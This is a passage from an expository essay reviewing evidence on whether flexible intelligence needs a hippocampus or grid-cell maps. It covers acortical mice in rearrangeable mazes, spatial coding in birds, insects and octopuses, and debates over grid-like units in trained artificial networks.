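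Gobbo and colleagues also recorded from CA1 while the rats waited in the start box, and found that cells with place fields at distant wells were already firing. In rats that relied on the room to navigate, most of these cells represented a single well, and cells for the correct well were more active before correct choices than before wrong ones. This is better evidence than replay alone that the hippocampus helps an animal plan, because silencing these cells changed what the rats did.

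### Mice that never had one

Markus Meister's laboratory at Caltech studies "acortical" mice, a strain born without a hippocampus or most of the neocortex. Turan began this work in a doctoral thesis, *Life Without Cortex* (2021), and found that the mice could navigate a complex labyrinth.

In the labyrinth, a mouse chooses between two corridors at each fork. Normal mice need fewer than ten rewards to learn a route equivalent to ten such choices, or one of 1,024 possible sequences. *Cognition Without Cortex* (Zheng, Turan et al., 2025) found that acortical mice took about three times as long as normal mice to find the water. But they learned a short route to it after finding it once, much as normal mice do.

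The laboratory then built a maze that it could rearrange, described in *Mice in the Manhattan Maze* (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, 2024). The maze has two layers of corridors, eleven running one way on the bottom and eleven at right angles on top. A sheet separates the layers, and mice can pass between them through holes in the sheet. The corridors cross at 121 points, each of which can be open or closed, so there are 2^121 possible maps, or more than 10^36. Thirsty mice ran back and forth between two water ports. Each of the three maps in the experiment required a sequence of nine turns.

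The 28 normal mice learned the first map in about ten round trips. After half an hour, one of them made the trip in about a tenth of the time it first took. The next day the mice still knew the first map, and they learned two new ones in about three round trips each.

Acortical mice took two to three times as long to solve the maze. But they eventually found the best routes in more than one map, and they learned the second and third maps faster than the first. One acortical mouse ran the same map on six days over more than two months. It solved the maze immediately on day 66, after a 34-day break.

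Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues published the full study, *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, in September 2026. They conclude that rapid spatial learning in mice does not strictly require either structure. They report that acortical mice keep every ability tested and remember the task for several weeks. The mice learn more slowly mainly because they explore inefficiently. The two-month memory result comes from a single animal, so the claim of several weeks is safer.

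The mice are not normal in other respects. *Life without Cortex* (Zheng, Turan and colleagues, 2024) found that they could escape from a predator and hunt prey, but they handled things clumsily with their front paws and failed to take shelter after fleeing. They repeated the same behaviors more than normal mice and explored less. A Stanford team has also bred mice in which most of the cortex and hippocampus do not develop, to make room for transplants of human brain tissue. According to Move the Needle's *Inside the mice growing human brain tissue* (2026), closer testing of those mice revealed problems with memory and fine coordination, so success in the Manhattan Maze does not mean that every kind of memory survives.

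### A map or a list of turns

A mouse could solve an unchanging maze without a map by memorising a sequence of nine turns. Animals can learn such habits without a hippocampus, as Packard and McGaugh's rats did when they came to turn left automatically. If that is all the acortical mice did, their success is weak evidence about whether flexible thought needs a map.

Normal mice seem to do more than memorise turns. One of the two new maps on the second day had the same sequence of turns as the old map, and the other had a different sequence. Mice that reused the memorised turns should have learned the first map much faster than the second, but the difference was marginal.

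The first trip home also took normal mice about half as long as the first trip out, although they had never run in that direction. A memorised list of turns doesn't help, because a mouse that went left, right, right on the way out has to go left, left, right on the way back. The mice had wandered a good deal before finding the far port and had presumably learned how the corridors connect. But trips home stayed shorter than trips out for some time afterwards, so part of the advantage may be that home was easier to find.

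The best evidence that acortical mice also do more than memorise turns is that they learned new mazes faster after the first one, whether or not the mazes contained loops. A list of turns for one maze would not help in another. But a mouse might also improve without a map of any particular maze, by learning what all the mazes have in common, such as that holes lead to the other layer.

The 2026 study by Zheng and colleagues adds another reason to think that the mice learn a layout. Computational models fitted to the behaviour of normal mice suggest that much of the learning happens before the first reward, as the animal builds an internal model of its surroundings. Tolman made a similar claim about rats that wandered through a maze without food. If the acortical mice learn in the same way, they form something like a map without a hippocampus, but this evidence depends on the computational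 models being right.

Shortcuts are a stricter test. In *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice*, normal mice searched an open maze with a hundred holes for hidden food. They learned to find it without landmarks and could take shortcuts they had never used, apparently by keeping track of their own movements. If acortical mice could take such shortcuts, or find a good detour when a familiar corridor was blocked, their behavior would be much harder to explain by lists of turns.

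A mouse may know the layout of a maze without needing the kind of map that place cells and grid cells provide. Walls restrict where it can go, so it only needs to know which corridor leads to which, as on the London Tube map. Morris's pool has no corridors, so a rat has to work out a direction from distant landmarks. Acortical mice might therefore fail in the pool even though they succeed in the maze. The results from 1982 and 2026 are compatible with each other and with the view that the hippocampus is needed mainly to find places in open space from new directions.

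### Losing the organ and never having it

The acortical mice learned a route after a single success, whereas Wijnen's rats could not learn a new goal in a single session without a hippocampus. The mice seem to have done something the rats could not, but the tasks were different. The rats had to add a new goal to a maze they already knew, and the old goal may have interfered. The rats also grew up with a hippocampus and then lost it, whereas the mice never had one, and a brain that develops without a hippocampus may use other circuits for fast learning. Similarly, children with early hippocampal damage learn facts better than people injured as adults.

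Zheng and colleagues argue that a few hours in the maze give the rest of the brain little opportunity to reorganise. This is a good reply to the suggestion that the brain adapts while the mouse is learning the task, but it does not address reorganisation before birth and in the weeks afterwards, when the rest of the brain was growing without the regions it normally connects with.

Experiments on adults avoid this problem. *Life without Cortex* also tested mice with fresh damage to the cortex and hippocampus, and Wijnen's rats were also born with a hippocampus. These experiments suggest that adult rodents can navigate and learn slowly without a hippocampus, but Wijnen's result gives reason to doubt that they can always learn fast.

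The Transmitter's report on the study, *Brain computes spatial location outside hippocampus* (2026), points out that it is also unclear whether normal mice learn the maze with the same circuits as acortical mice. A mouse may use its hippocampus if it has one and some other structure if it doesn't. Even among normal mice, the brain areas a task needs can depend on the animal's past experience. Arlt, Barroso-Luque and Kira (2022), in *Cognitive experience alters cortical involvement in goal-directed navigation*, found that mice with different earlier training used different areas of cortex to solve the same navigation problem.

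These doubts limit what we can learn from acortical mice about the hippocampus in a normal brain. But the mice had no hippocampus and still learned quickly and did better on new mazes, so the organ isn't necessary for the abilities tested.

### Position signals across the brain

If other structures can guide a mouse through a maze, they should carry information about where the mouse is. The Transmitter also describes a second September preprint, in which an independent team found spatial information throughout the brains of normal mice.

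Recordings at University College London show one way to look for such information. In any brain area, a neuron that fires at one spot may be responding to what the animal sees there, to its speed, or to an expected reward. To separate these possibilities, van Beest, Terry and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Navigation Engages a Distributed Neural Representation*, used a virtual corridor whose two halves looked and sounded identical. A neuron that responds only to a landmark should fire equally in both halves, while one that represents position should fire more in one half. They also varied how far the mouse moved along the corridor for each turn of its running wheel, so that position no longer matched the distance run.

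The first analysis covered 15,694 neurons in 24 mice. Knowing the mouse's position improved predictions of activity for about 13 per cent of neurons on average across areas, and about 15 per cent in the hippocampal regions. *Spatial Navigation Engages a Distributed Neural Representation* (2026), which covers more than 20,000 neurons, puts the overall share at 23 per cent, so the exact figure is unsettled. The preference for one half of the corridor was strongest in the midbrain, the primary motor cortex and the primary somatosensory cortex, which handles touch. In most regions, a decoder could predict the mouse's position from neural activity better than chance.

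In *Brainwide encoding of mixed navigational signals*, a talk on the same work, van Beest (2026) described the hippocampus as only modestly richer in spatial signals than the rest of the brain. Like most regions, it consisted largely of neurons that combine position with running, sensation or reward.

In *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) followed more than 110,000 neurons near the surface of the cortex over 47 days while mice ran a figure-of-eight maze. They found the highest proportions of spatially tuned neurons in the visual cortex and the retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain. The geometry of the whole population's activity mirrored the layout of the maze.

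These findings weaken the idea that only the hippocampus represents position, but they don't show that other areas could do so alone. *Consolidation of cellular memory representations in superficial neocortex* (Esteves, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reports that mice need an intact hippocampus both to learn a virtual space and to develop a representation of it in the neocortex. *Hierarchical Gradients of Encoded Spatial and Sensory Information in the Neocortex* (Demchuk, 2026) reports that damage to the upper hippocampus weakens these cortical signals. Some of the position signals in a normal mouse's cortex therefore probably depend on the hippocampus.

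Acortical mice have no hippocampus to supply such signals and little neocortex to receive them. If their brains represent position, they probably do so in deeper structures such as the midbrain, the striatum and the thalamus, which all carry position signals in normal mice. The natural way to test the cell-code reading would be to record from these structures while an acortical mouse runs the maze. Position along a corridor has only one dimension, so the recordings at University College London can't show whether any of these areas contains a two-dimensional map, let alone a grid.

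### From mazes to general intelligence

Mice are not generally intelligent in the sense that matters here, so a mouse without a hippocampus does not refute the claim that general intelligence requires one. But it does undermine a common argument for that claim, which is that general intelligence needs fast learning and generalisation, and that these need a hippocampus. The second premise is false for mice, at least in mazes.

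The premise might still be true of people. Zheng and colleagues conclude in *Life without Cortex* that rodents use the cortex and hippocampus in ways "categorically different from primates", and they advise caution in applying results from mice to human psychiatric disorders. Similarly, a mouse that manages without a hippocampus doesn't show that a child could. Rodents are also unusually good at running mazes. A nine-turn route is little to remember, and a problem with many more parts might exceed what the remaining structures can store.

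Slow exploration is the deficit most relevant to general intelligence, because animals and people learn unfamiliar kinds of tasks by exploring. A mouse that keeps revisiting the same corridors of a closed maze still reaches the water eventually, but in a setting with far more possibilities it might never find what it needs. The mouse may explore slowly because it does not remember where it has been, which is the kind of memory the hippocampus is thought to provide.

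The cause may also be much less specific. *Innate Navigation*, a Caltech thesis on the labyrinth, notes similar navigation deficits in mice with trimmed whiskers, mice that had lost their smell neurons, mice on opiates and mice without a cortex or hippocampus. Mice with trimmed whiskers still have a hippocampus, so slow learning in the labyrinth does not by itself show that a mouse lacks a map.

Acortical mice still seem to be able to do what the weakest reading requires, which is to store new experience quickly and relate it to old. They learned a route after succeeding once, remembered it for weeks and learned later mazes faster, so some other part of the brain must store what they learn.

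## Species whose brains are built differently

Brains differ far more between species than between a normal mouse and one bred without a hippocampus, so comparing species can show which parts of the mammalian brain an intelligent animal can do without.

The evidence a species can provide depends on how broadly intelligent it is and where its memory system came from. Crows and humans inherited their hippocampi from a common ancestor, so their similarity doesn't show that evolution would arrive at a hippocampus twice. Insects and octopuses have no hippocampus, and their ancestors diverged from ours more than 500 million years ago, so they probably evolved any similar mechanism separately. If they are generally intelligent without such a mechanism, then general intelligence doesn't require one.

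### One organ in many shapes

All vertebrates seem to have some version of the hippocampus. Kunze and Treves (2024), in *Neural computation in the mammalian hippocampus*, attribute the differences in its position to how the brain develops in the embryo. The brain starts as a tube, with the tissue that will become the hippocampus along the top. In mammals, birds and reptiles, the sides of the tube bulge outwards at the front, which leaves the hippocampus on the inner face of each hemisphere. In most bony fish, the tube splits open along the top instead, and the same tissue ends up on the outer side. This difference probably arose more than 400 million years ago.

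Differences in brain structure have had surprisingly little effect on what the hippocampus and its counterparts do. Goldfish with damage to the corresponding region have trouble learning places, as rats with hippocampal damage do in Morris's pool. So do turtles, although they can still learn to head for a cue. Pigeons with hippocampal damage are worse at finding their way home over long distances. The evidence on lizards is unclear.

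Basu and Nagel's *Neural circuits for goal-directed navigation across species* lists fish among the animals with place cells. In 2024 Chuyu Yang and colleagues reported place cells in the forebrains of zebrafish larvae a few millimetres long. Goldfish have cells that respond to the distance and direction of the tank wall, much like boundary vector cells in rats. Ronen Segev's group found these cells in a central part of the forebrain, not in the region that corresponds to the hippocampus. So fish represent space in some of the same ways as mammals, though perhaps not always in the corresponding brain region.

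The hippocampus varies more in internal structure than in function. According to *Context-Dependent Egr1 Expression in the Avian Hippocampus*, the bird hippocampus lacks clear layers, the mostly one-way loop between its parts, and perhaps the dentate gyrus. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024) measured which genes were active in 91,829 cells from the chicken pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which includes the hippocampus. One type of cell matched the mouse's dentate gyrus and lay where a dentate gyrus should be. A neighbouring type matched CA3, but the search for CA1 was inconclusive.

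Kunze and Treves nevertheless call the dentate gyrus a mammalian invention for all practical purposes. In mammals, it sends CA3 a special set of fibres with a few very strong connections, and nobody has reported anything like them in reptiles. Both views can be right, because birds could have inherited the cells without the wiring. If so, an animal can use its hippocampus to remember places without the mammalian circuit. If birds are also generally intelligent, the organ reading is too strict if it requires that circuit.

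### Bird and mammal forebrains

For the first half of the twentieth century, most anatomists thought birds acted largely by reflex. Birds have no six-layered neocortex, and most of the neurons in their pallium lie in clusters. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes how this view changed. In the 1960s Harvey Karten traced connections in the brains of pigeons and other birds and found circuits much like those of the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals inherited these circuits from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and found that the bird and mammal structures grow from different parts of the pallium, which suggested they evolved separately.

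In February 2025 the journal *Science* published studies that combined the two approaches. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, marked neurons in chick embryos according to when they formed, and compared chicks with mice and geckos. In these sensory circuits, some neurons receive signals from the thalamus, others combine the signals, and others send the result out of the pallium. The receiving neurons form first in the chick structure that Karten had studied, whereas in mice other cortical neurons form before them. The two circuits also grow from different regions of the embryo. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the similar circuits evolved independently.

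In the same issue, Zaremba and colleagues reported that birds and mammals share most types of inhibitory neuron, and that the excitatory types are similar in the hippocampal region but have diverged widely elsewhere. The old dispute is not quite over. Maria Tosches, who studies the evolution of the vertebrate brain, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right, while Karten's former colleague Onur Güntürkün thought the findings were closer to Karten's view. A third study found that chickens, mice and humans share some stretches of DNA that influence how these regions develop.

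If the circuits did evolve separately, birds are good evidence that intelligence doesn't require a layered cortex. They are weak evidence about whether it requires a hippocampus, because they inherited theirs, along with its cell types, from an ancestor they share with mammals. Vertebrates have kept the organ for hundreds of millions of years, so it must be useful to them, but a brain with a different history might not need one.

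### How crows solve problems

Some birds are intelligent enough to make the comparison interesting. Ravens plan for the future, and crows count and use tools. In 2018 Auguste von Bayern and colleagues reported that New Caledonian crows had joined short pieces into a tool long enough to reach food, without being trained to. Güntürkün told Quanta Magazine that birds whose brains weigh 10 grams can do roughly what chimpanzees do with brains forty times heavier. He was judging from a collection of separate tests. No crow has shown anything like the breadth of human learning, but crows have a better claim to general intelligence than mice do.

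The crow's hippocampus may contribute less to its intelligence than one would expect. In two human studies, 12 to 15 per cent of hippocampal neurons responded to categories of things. *Neurons in the Hippocampus of Crows Lack Responses to Non-spatial Abstract Categories* reports finding no such cells in crows, and notes that they are also missing from the hippocampus of non-human mammals. If crows grasp categories, they probably do so mainly with other parts of the brain.

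If the crow hippocampus contributes to problem solving, it probably does so through the nidopallium caudolaterale, a region towards the back of the bird forebrain that does much of what the prefrontal cortex does in mammals. *Input and Output Connections of the Crow Nidopallium Caudolaterale* describes a dense cluster of cells at the front of the hippocampal formation that project to this region, a link that earlier studies in pigeons and zebra finches had not found. The cluster could supply information about places. The mammalian hippocampus is also connected to the frontal lobes. To show that crows need the hippocampus to solve problems, researchers would have to silence it while the crows tried to solve them.

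### Remembering where the seeds are

Food-caching birds provide the best evidence of what the bird hippocampus does. Chickadees hide tens of thousands of seeds and retrieve them later. To find a seed by memory, a bird has to store its location after a single visit and keep it separate from thousands of similar ones. Damage to the hippocampus disrupts this kind of storage, which is necessary for general intelligence under the functional reading.

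Birds may remember more than where they hid food. *Why might animals remember?* reviews experiments in which Clayton and Dickinson let scrub jays bury peanuts, which keep, and wax worms, which the birds prefer but which rot. The jays went for the worms if they had buried them recently, and for the peanuts if the worms had had time to rot. They must have remembered what they had hidden, where, and roughly how long ago.

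Recordings suggest how the hippocampus keeps such memories apart. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which chickadees hid sunflower seeds in an arena with 128 small holes while electrodes recorded from their place cells. Each time a bird hid a seed, some of its hippocampal cells fired in a distinct pattern, which did not depend on the bird's position or on whether a seed was present. *Barcode activity in a recurrent network model of the hippocampus* calls these patterns "barcodes". They are much like the index that Teyler and DiScenna proposed, since a barcode can identify an event without resembling it.

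*Hoarding titmice predominantly use Familiarity, and not Recollection, when remembering cache locations* argues that titmice mostly recognise a site as one they have used, without recalling the occasion. It predicts that recollection plays a larger part in the crow family, which includes scrub jays. In *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food*, the birds hid some peanuts soaked in water and some soaked in bitter quinine. They clearly disliked the bitter ones but did not distinguish between the two kinds of cache when they came back. The evidence that titmice store locations quickly is therefore stronger than the evidence that they remember whole events.

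### Place cells without a lattice

According to *Spatial cognition and the avian hippocampus*, place cells in birds were first clearly demonstrated in recent recordings from tufted titmice, which cache food, and zebra finches, which do not. The titmice had more place cells than the finches. Pigeons and quails have fewer than either species. *Neural Substrates of Homing Pigeon Spatial Navigation* reports that only 7.5 per cent of location-responsive cells in pigeons were true place cells. In *Directional tuning in the hippocampal formation of birds*, Ben-Yishay, Krivoruchko and colleagues generally found no place, grid or border cells in Japanese quails walking around an arena, although about 12 per cent of the neurons were head-direction cells.

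Place cells may be more common in species that have to remember many exact locations. But experimenters made few recordings from the densely packed layers of the pigeon hippocampus, which could contain more place cells. For now, the findings in quails and pigeons are a reason to doubt that all birds rely on many place cells to navigate.

Grid cells are a stricter test of the cell-code reading, and the evidence from birds counts against that reading. In *An entorhinal-like region in food-caching birds*, Applegate, Gutnichenko and colleagues (2023) traced connections in the brains of black-capped chickadees. They found a region beside the hippocampus that is its largest source of input and also receives its output, as the entorhinal cortex does in mammals. They recorded from the corresponding region in tufted titmice, which are larger and can carry a miniature microscope on their heads. Many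 cells there resembled those in the rodent entorhinal cortex, including border cells and cells tuned to speed or head direction.

In the front part of this region, 405 of 1,270 recorded cells were spatial, and 258 of those fired at more than one location. None fired in a regular enough lattice to pass the standard test for a grid cell. Some spaced their firing locations more evenly than chance would predict, as grid cells do in flying bats. Applegate and colleagues conclude that firing at several locations is fundamental to the region and that regular spacing isn't.

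This is a problem for Chandra and colleagues' model, which lost almost all of its ability to generalise when random patterns replaced its grid cells. They could reply that an uneven layout of firing in the room might still come from an orderly set of rings in the brain. Recording many of the titmouse cells at once would test this by showing whether they always keep the same firing relationships to one another. Until someone does this, titmice are evidence that an animal can have a good memory for places without the regular lattice typical of grid cells.

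Applegate and colleagues offer three explanations for the region's resemblance to the entorhinal cortex. Birds and mammals may have inherited the shared features from a common ancestor, they may have evolved them separately because they are useful, or a hippocampal circuit may naturally produce similar activity as it learns to navigate. All three can be partly true. Only the second would make the birds evidence of independent evolution, which is hard to establish because the region sits next to an inherited hippocampus.

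### Cells for the place an animal looks at

A place cell in a rat fires when the rat is in a particular place, but an animal with sharp vision often needs to think about a place before it goes there. In *Remote activation of place codes by gaze in a highly visual animal*, Payne and Aronov (2025) studied this in chickadees, which shift their gaze mainly by moving their heads. A bird sat on a central perch and looked at four feeders. When it looked at the right one, a dim light came on, and it could fly over for a piece of seed.

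Of 1,929 excitatory cells in seven birds, 62 per cent were place cells and 57 per cent responded to gaze. The same cells tended to do both. Among cells that clearly preferred one feeder as a place and one as a gaze target, the two feeders matched in 95 per cent of cases, compared with about 25 per cent by chance. For example, a cell that fired when the bird went to the north-east feeder usually also fired when the bird only looked at it. Part of the response began before the bird's head moved, and seems to have predicted what the bird was about to see.

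In primates, looking seems even more important. In *Hippocampal Revolutions*, Rolls reviews recordings from macaques walking freely around a laboratory. Most spatial cells, which Rolls calls spatial view cells, fired when the monkey looked at a particular part of the room, wherever it was standing. The activity of one such cell over half a second carried 0.217 bits of information about where the monkey was looking and 0.001 bits about where it was. For the first few minutes of complete darkness, the cells still fired when the monkey moved its eyes towards the right part of the room. After that, their activity no longer tracked where it was looking.

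Other laboratories have found similar cells in marmosets and in people playing a treasure-hunting game on a screen. Rolls infers that the primate hippocampus is mainly for remembering events, by linking a viewed location with an object or a face, and that the idea of a cognitive map relies too much on research in rats. These conclusions go further than the evidence, since Rolls's own group found a few place cells in macaques, and Basu and Nagel list monkeys and humans among the species that have them.

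The primate evidence matters because humans are the clearest case of general intelligence. If human hippocampal cells mostly represent the places a person is looking at, then general intelligence can't depend on the rat's code for its own position. Payne and Aronov suggest a description that covers both codes, in which the hippocampus represents whichever location currently matters to the animal. A cell code defined that broadly is hardly different from a map-like format.

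### The compass in a fly's brain

Insects navigate well with no hippocampus. They rely on the central complex, a group of connected structures in the middle of the brain that all arthropods share. In the fruit fly, one of these structures is a ring of "compass neurons". At any moment one patch of the ring is active, and its position represents the direction the fly is facing. The patch moves around the ring as the fly turns. It can align with a visible landmark or the wind, but it persists without either and still moves when the fly turns in the dark.

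According to Basu and Nagel, the ring's connections keep a single patch active and let it slide, an arrangement called a ring attractor. Theorists had proposed this arrangement for head-direction cells in vertebrates before anyone mapped the fly's wiring. Recordings have since revealed a similar network in the zebrafish brainstem.

The compass feeds a second structure, the fan-shaped body, which has the right layout for arithmetic with directions. Activity across a row of its cells forms a wave. The position of the peak represents an angle and the height of the wave represents a length, so one wave represents a vector. To add two vectors, the cells only have to add their inputs. Take north as 0 degrees and east as 90. A journey of 3 metres north is a wave of height 3 with its peak at 0, and a journey of 4 metres east is a wave of height 4 with its peak at 90. The cell at angle θ adds them:

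3 cos θ + 4 cos(θ − 90°) = 5 cos(θ − 53°), to the nearest degree

The sum is a wave of height 5 with its peak at 53 degrees. An insect that had made both journeys would be 5 metres from its nest and would have to head in the opposite direction, at 233 degrees, to get home. Experiments have shown that flies add vectors to work out which way they are travelling. It is still a hypothesis that insects also keep a running total in this structure, which is what a desert ant needs.

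Output cells on the two sides of the brain compare the fly's heading with a stored goal direction and turn the fly until its heading matches the goal. A fly needs its compass to hold a steady angle to the sun, but not to walk straight towards a landmark it can see. Similarly, rats need a hippocampus to find a hidden platform but not a visible one.

Basu and Nagel nevertheless think that the two systems compute differently. The hippocampus has a flexible code for places that can extend to sounds and smells, whereas the central complex has a simpler code for directions that needs very few neurons. Nobody knows whether any invertebrate has something like place cells. Researchers usually record from flies whose heads are fixed in place, and place cells would be easy to miss in an animal that isn't moving through a room.

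### Do honeybees have a map?

A bee that tracked only its homing vector, the direction and distance back to the hive, could return from anywhere it had flown. But if someone caught it and released it elsewhere, it would fly the old vector and miss the hive. Researchers have therefore moved bees to test whether they have mental maps.

In 1986 James Gould caught bees as they left the hive for a familiar feeding site and released them at a different spot, from which they could not see the site. They flew straight towards it, and he concluded that they had a mental map. When Fred Dyer repeated the experiment in 1991, bees released where they could see landmarks familiar from their usual route also flew straight towards the site. Bees released in a quarry, without that view, flew in the direction that would have been right from the hive.

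In 2005, Randolf Menzel and colleagues published a study that tracked displaced bees by radar. From many release points around the hive, the bees first flew the direction and distance they had been about to fly, then searched, and then flew home, either directly or by way of the feeder. In 2014, a team including Menzel used an anaesthetic to shift bees' internal clocks, which made them misread the direction of the sun. The bees still corrected their course and got home. Insect researchers including Dyer replied that the bees could have done this by comparing the skyline with views they remembered from earlier flights.

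The strongest sceptical argument comes from a computer model that Holk Cruse and Rüdiger Wehner published in 2011. It stores separate vectors and remembered views, never combines them into one representation, and still takes new shortcuts. The bee experiments therefore don't prove that there is a map in the insect brain. Tolman took new routes as a sign of a map, but they are weak evidence for one unless the experimenter can rule out navigation by separate vectors and views.

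If the sceptics are right, bees show that flexible navigation doesn't need a map-like format, but that tells us little about flexible thought. Bees can also learn abstract rules. In 2001, Martin Giurfa and colleagues showed that honeybees could learn to choose the pattern that matched one they had just seen, or the one that didn't, and could apply the rule to new patterns and even transfer it from colours to smells. They do this without a hippocampus and with fewer than a million neurons, but it is far from the ability to learn almost any kind of task.

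### The octopus's vertical lobe

Octopuses are a better candidate for general intelligence without a hippocampus. They escape from aquarium tanks, solve puzzles, unscrew jar lids and carry shells to use as shields. According to Quanta Magazine, the structures behind these abilities resemble ours only in being made of neurons. Octopus memory depends heavily on the vertical lobe, at the top of the brain.

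In the 1950s Brian Boycott and J. Z. Young used small electric shocks to train octopuses not to attack a crab when it appeared with a white square. After the experimenters removed the vertical lobe, the octopuses attacked again. They could still see, move and hunt, and they could relearn to hold back if the trials came a few minutes apart, but the learning did not last. This memory loss closely resembles amnesia in people.

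Later work found that connections in the octopus's vertical lobe strengthen with use, similar to the long-lasting strengthening seen in the hippocampus. In 2008 Tal Shomrat and colleagues either cut the main input to the lobe or stimulated it so strongly that its connections could not strengthen further. After either treatment, octopuses remembered their training less well the next day.

In the lobe, about 1.8 million incoming fibres spread their signals over some 25 million tiny cells, which pass them on to only about 65,000 large output cells. The mushroom bodies, the insect brain's centres for learning about smells, have a similar layout, as does the start of the hippocampal circuit in mammals. Kunze and Treves estimate that one side of the rat brain has 1.2 million main cells in the dentate gyrus and 220,000 in the next stage of the circuit. Spreading signals over many cells makes similar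 experiences activate different sets of cells, so the network can store a new experience quickly without overwriting old ones.

### What repeated solutions point to

When distant lineages arrive at the same solution, the problem probably has few good ones. Keeping track of direction may be such a problem, since the ring attractor in flies resembles the head-direction system in vertebrates. But any animal that moves has to keep track of direction, whether or not it is intelligent, so the resemblance is evidence of what navigation requires but only weak evidence of what thinking requires.

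The memory centres are more relevant, because storing experience quickly is part of learning in general. Mammals, insects and octopuses all have a specialised region that stores new associations and spreads its input over many cells. This similarity supports the functional reading better than any evidence from birds or fish, but doesn't prove it. Birds may remember thousands of food caches without the dentate wiring that produces the spreading in mammals, so even this part of the design may be optional.

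The three cases may not be fully independent either. In 2016 Gabriella Wolff and Nicholas Strausfeld argued that the mushroom bodies and the hippocampus descend from a single learning centre in the common ancestor of insects and vertebrates. They pointed to similar layouts and to shared proteins involved in lasting memories. But those proteins also take part in memory in many kinds of neuron, so they are not strong evidence that the whole centre has one origin. Tosches calls the range of intelligent brains outside the vertebrates "a wild west", which fits poorly with the idea that they are all variations on one inherited plan.

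The octopus is the most serious natural challenge to the organ reading, but the evidence for its general intelligence comes largely from feats of manipulation and fairly simple learning experiments. Few researchers have tested whether octopuses can carry a rule from one kind of problem to another, as crows and apes can. Common octopuses usually live only a year or two and mostly alone, so they have little time to build up knowledge and few others to learn from. An octopus that could learn as widely as a crow would show that crow-level general intelligence can arise in a lineage that never had a hippocampus.

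## Artificial networks that develop map-like codes

Unlike related species, artificial neural networks do not inherit a brain from a common ancestor. If a network not modelled on a brain develops place cells or grid cells, it may do so because the code suits the task. It may also do so because of its designers' choices, since most designers know what a grid cell looks like and hope to find one.

Researchers have drawn conclusions of different strength from networks that develop map-like codes. A code is useful for a task if networks that have it do the task better or with fewer units. It is unavoidable if networks develop it regardless of their design and training. A single network that does the task without the code shows that the code is neither unavoidable nor necessary, though it may still be useful.

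### Learning to keep track of a position

Most of this work concerns path integration, which most theorists think is the function of grid cells. Researchers simulate an animal wandering around a square box and train a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, to compute the animal's position at each step from its velocity. They then run the trained network along many long paths, map each unit's average activity over the floor of the box, and look for a triangular lattice. The usual measure, the grid score, is high if a unit's map looks much the same when rotated by 60 degrees.

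Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained recurrent neural networks and found units with regular lattices, though often square ones (*Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, 2018). Banino, Barry and colleagues reported triangular patterns in a larger network (*Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents*, 2018). DeepMind (2018), where most of that team worked, described the project as a test of the theory that grid cells support vector-based navigation, which means working out the direction and distance of a goal and heading straight for it. An agent with the grid-like units took shortcuts much as mammals do.

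The shortcuts suggest that the code is useful, but the units were less convincing as grid cells. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) reports that the units' grid scores were no higher than those of smoothed random noise. The network also lost track of the simulated animal when the animal left the training box through a gap where a wall had been. Its units usually stayed at the values they had at the edge, whereas real grid cells keep firing in new territory.

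Sorscher and colleagues got regular triangular lattices from a simpler network. They kept its units from taking negative values, since a neuron can't fire at a negative rate, and penalised strong connections, which helped the network track positions outside the box. The network output a position by activating units that imitate place cells. The lattices became triangular only if each of these output units had a "surround", a ring around its place field where its activity fell below the resting level. The same method worked in three network designs, including one that did no path integration.

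Their theory explains why. Outputs with surrounds vary most strongly at one spatial scale, so the network can reproduce them efficiently by combining waves of that wavelength running in different directions across the box. Two waves at right angles make a square lattice, and three waves at 120 degrees make a triangular one. The triangular lattice may then be favoured because it needs less activity, as Dordek and colleagues proposed in 2016. If each wave swings between −1 and 1, the sum of two ranges from −2 to 2, while the sum of three ranges from −1.5 to 3. A unit whose activity can't go below zero has to raise the whole pattern until its lowest point reaches zero. With both patterns scaled to the same variance, the square one has to be raised by 2 and the triangular one by only about 1.2.

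### Eleven thousand networks

Sorscher and colleagues had published an earlier version of this theory in 2019. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, then tested how often grid-like units appear by training more than 11,000 networks that differed in architecture, training method and how the output encoded position. They counted a network as a path integrator if its average error was under 10 centimetres in a box 2.2 metres wide, and as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit had a grid score above 0.8.

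Most of the networks learned to track position, but few had any grid-like units. Networks didn't develop grid cells if they reported plain coordinates or if their output units had ordinary bell-shaped place fields. Grid-like lattices depended on giving the place fields a very specific kind of surround, which real place cells do not have. One series of papers gave one formula for this surround in the text but used another in the published code. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks with the formula in the text, no lattices developed.

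Even among the successful networks, almost all had a single grid spacing, which grew with the field width the programmer had chosen. A rat, by contrast, has several modules with different spacings. Schaeffer and colleagues think it highly unlikely that such networks would have predicted grid cells if nobody had already discovered them.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that triangular lattices appear exactly when their theory predicts them. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, argued that the theory is about the outputs the programmer chooses and has little to do with path integration. Networks that receive no movement signal can develop lattices if they train on the same outputs. Schaeffer's group also examined new code from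 Sorscher's group that produced square lattices from ordinary place fields. These lattices depended on a high rate of dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and on particular training settings. Without these, the lattices disappeared, but the network still tracked position well.

The two sides agree that artificial networks can learn path integration without a grid code, and that training does not always produce one. If lattices appear only under the conditions of Sorscher's theory, then networks outside those conditions track position without them, and Schaeffer's experiments produced thousands of such networks.

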